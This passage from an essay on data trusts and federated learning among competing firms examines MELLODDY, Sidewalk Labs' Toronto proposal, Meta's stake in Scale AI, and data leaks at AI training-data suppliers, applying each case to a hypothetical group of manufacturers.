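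This design might also suit A, B and C. The shared part could learn to recognise vibration patterns, while each firm's private part predicted the faults that matter in its own factory. The firms would not have to agree on common fault codes, which would save C some of the work of rereading its old repair notes. They would still need to measure vibration compatibly.

The ten companies trained models on more than 2.6 billion data points from over 21 million molecules. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that each company improved its models overall, though for some this may mean only one of the two types they tested. The project partners put the typical improvement at about 4 per cent for models that sort molecules into active and inactive, and 2 per cent for models that estimate how active they are. They also reported a 10 per cent increase in the range of molecules for which the models could make confident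 predictions. The gains were larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug.

These are modest gains in prediction, and they do not show that any company found a better drug or found one sooner. Still, MELLODDY is the best evidence here that direct competitors will sometimes help each other train commercially useful models. The companies knew that every partner would get the improved shared part of the model.

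Concern about competitive advantage may have been weak in this case. Better predictions help a company choose molecules for its own projects, and two companies with the same shared part may still work on different diseases. Problems such as toxicity also affect all the companies. A, B and C, however, make similar products for the same customers, so the benefit to a rival is easier to see.

MELLODDY also provides little evidence about the value of an independent steward. Universities and technology companies helped build and run the system, and outsiders audited its security, but the pharmaceutical companies were partners in the project and software enforced most of their agreement. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the privacy of both the data and the finished models among the project's aims, and the companies seem to have relied on not having to trust anyone with either.

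| | ASIAS | PARTS | MELLODDY |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each company supplies | Flight-recorder data and staff reports | Features installed in each vehicle | Masked updates to the shared part of a model |
| What its rivals receive | Industry averages and the results of approved studies | Combined results | The improved shared part |
| Who decides on new uses | A board of government, industry and union members | All members, by consensus | The project partners |
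| Who pays | Mainly the FAA | The US transport department | The EU and the companies |

### Federated training since MELLODDY

In 2025 five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) joined a project to improve OpenFold3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and how drug molecules attach to them. Public databases contain many protein structures, but relatively few of the kind that matter most for designing drugs. The companies have thousands more that they have never published. Apheris, a German software company, provides the federated system that lets each company keep its structures on its own computers.

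The companies' decision to join suggests that MELLODDY did not deter the industry. But their announcements described plans, so they are not evidence that the shared model outperforms what each company could train alone.

Eli Lilly tried a different arrangement that September. Its TuneLab service lets selected biotechnology companies use models trained on Lilly's research data. In return, they contribute training data through a federated system that an outside company hosts. The economic models predict refusal to share mainly between close competitors. Small biotechnology companies are often potential partners or suppliers of new drugs to Lilly, so it may gain from helping them succeed even though it has by far the most data.

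### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

People may distrust a data trust if the company that designs it also wants the data. In October 2018 Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, proposed a "civic data trust" for Quayside, a district it hoped to build on Toronto's waterfront. Sensors there would have collected data on traffic, energy use and public spaces. Under a later version of the plan, an independent body would have reviewed all applications, including Sidewalk's own, to collect or use this data.

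Sidewalk said it would get no special rights to the data. But it had written the first set of rules, and its business in the district depended on collecting data. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising the company, resigned that month. She had wanted everyone to remove identifying details as soon as they collected data, and Sidewalk said it could not guarantee that other companies would.

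The essay from the Global Solutions Initiative credits Sidewalk's proposal with much of the sudden interest in data trusts. It also warns that large, well-financed interests trying to maximise data sharing were shaping the public debate. It argues that companies are not designed to settle political disputes over the public good, because they exist to create value for a narrow group of people.

In October 2019 Sidewalk and Waterfront Toronto, the public body in charge of the site, agreed to drop the trust and rely on existing privacy law and public oversight. Sidewalk abandoned the whole project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic. Distrust of the data plans was only one of the project's difficulties. Critics had also objected to how much land Sidewalk wanted and to its proposed share of tax revenue.

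The trust never operated, so no one can know whether its independent body would have resisted Sidewalk. The opposition also came mostly from residents and privacy experts, not from Sidewalk's competitors. The manufacturers would face a closer parallel if M, the machine-tool maker, offered to design their trust and pay for its first two years. M could use the failure records to improve its machines, but also to sell the firms more expensive service contracts. The firms would do better to choose the steward and write its rules themselves, even if they accepted some of M's money.

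### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepared training data for many of Meta's rivals. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale held secrets belonging to several competitors, and one of them now owned almost half of the company. It was not a data trust, however, because it sold each customer a separate service and did not pool their data.

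Scale's contractors wrote sample answers, rated models' responses and labelled images. Such work can reveal what a developer is planning. If Google ordered thousands of corrected answers about tax law, for example, someone at Scale could guess that Google was preparing a model for accountants and that its current model made mistakes. Scale said it remained independent and Meta would not have access to other customers' confidential information.

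Reuters, relying mostly on unnamed sources, reported within days that several customers were leaving. Only OpenAI publicly confirmed its departure, in a statement to Bloomberg.

| Customer | What news organisations reported | What the company confirmed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to end most of its work with Scale, after expecting to spend about $200 million with it in 2025 | Nothing |
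| OpenAI | Had begun to pull back months before the deal | It was winding down its work with Scale |
| Microsoft | Was pulling back | Nothing |
| xAI | Was looking to leave | Nothing |

OpenAI's case is weaker evidence than Google's, since OpenAI said it was already reducing its work with Scale before Meta invested, partly because it needed more specialised data. The timing of Google's reported decision and the amount of money involved make it stronger evidence, but Google did not explain the decision publicly.

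In July Scale dismissed about 200 employees, 14 per cent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its new chief executive said it had expanded too quickly and cited changes in demand. The cuts may be due partly to lost customers and partly to the quality of Scale's work. TechCrunch reported in August that Meta's new AI laboratory was also buying data from Scale's competitors and that some researchers there thought poorly of Scale's work. Meta denied there was a quality problem.

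The reports make it likely that some rivals left Scale because it had lost its independence, but that does not mean its independence had attracted them. They had hired Scale because they needed labelled data, much as landlords had given data to RealPage because they wanted help setting rents.

Customers could also leave Scale fairly easily. Other companies, such as Surge AI and Turing, offered similar services, and a customer that switched did not lose access to anyone else's data. But if A left a data trust, it might lose a model that it could not replace. A might therefore stay even if it no longer fully trusted the steward, so a participant's decision to stay does not prove that it is satisfied.

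The customers' fear also differed from the competitive-advantage concern. Google had not agreed to let Meta benefit from its orders, so Meta could have benefited only through a leak or misuse. An independent supplier can offer real protection against that. In a trust, however, B would gain from A's data through a use that A had approved.

### Leaks at suppliers that serve several AI developers

An intermediary can expose its customers' secrets even if no competitor owns a stake in it. In June 2025, shortly after the Meta deal, Business Insider found that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of it concerned confidential work for Google, Meta and xAI. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly. The exposure resulted from careless working habits and could have happened without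 Meta's money.

The following spring, hackers attacked Mercor, which hires specialists to write and check training material for several leading AI developers. Mercor said in March 2026 that the attack was linked to a compromised version of LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect to AI models. Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI confirmed it was checking whether the attack had exposed its training data, but said it had not stopped its current projects.

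No large AI developer owned part of Mercor, but Meta reportedly reacted to the breach much as Google had reacted when Scale lost its independence. Developers seem to care whether a supplier can keep secrets, and a conflict of interest is only one reason to doubt that it can. A supplier that serves several rivals is also an attractive target, because one successful attack can expose all of their secrets.

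A, B and C can limit what a breach exposes by keeping their raw records at their own factories or having the steward delete records it no longer needs. Choosing a steward with no stake in their industry would not make the steward's servers harder to break into.
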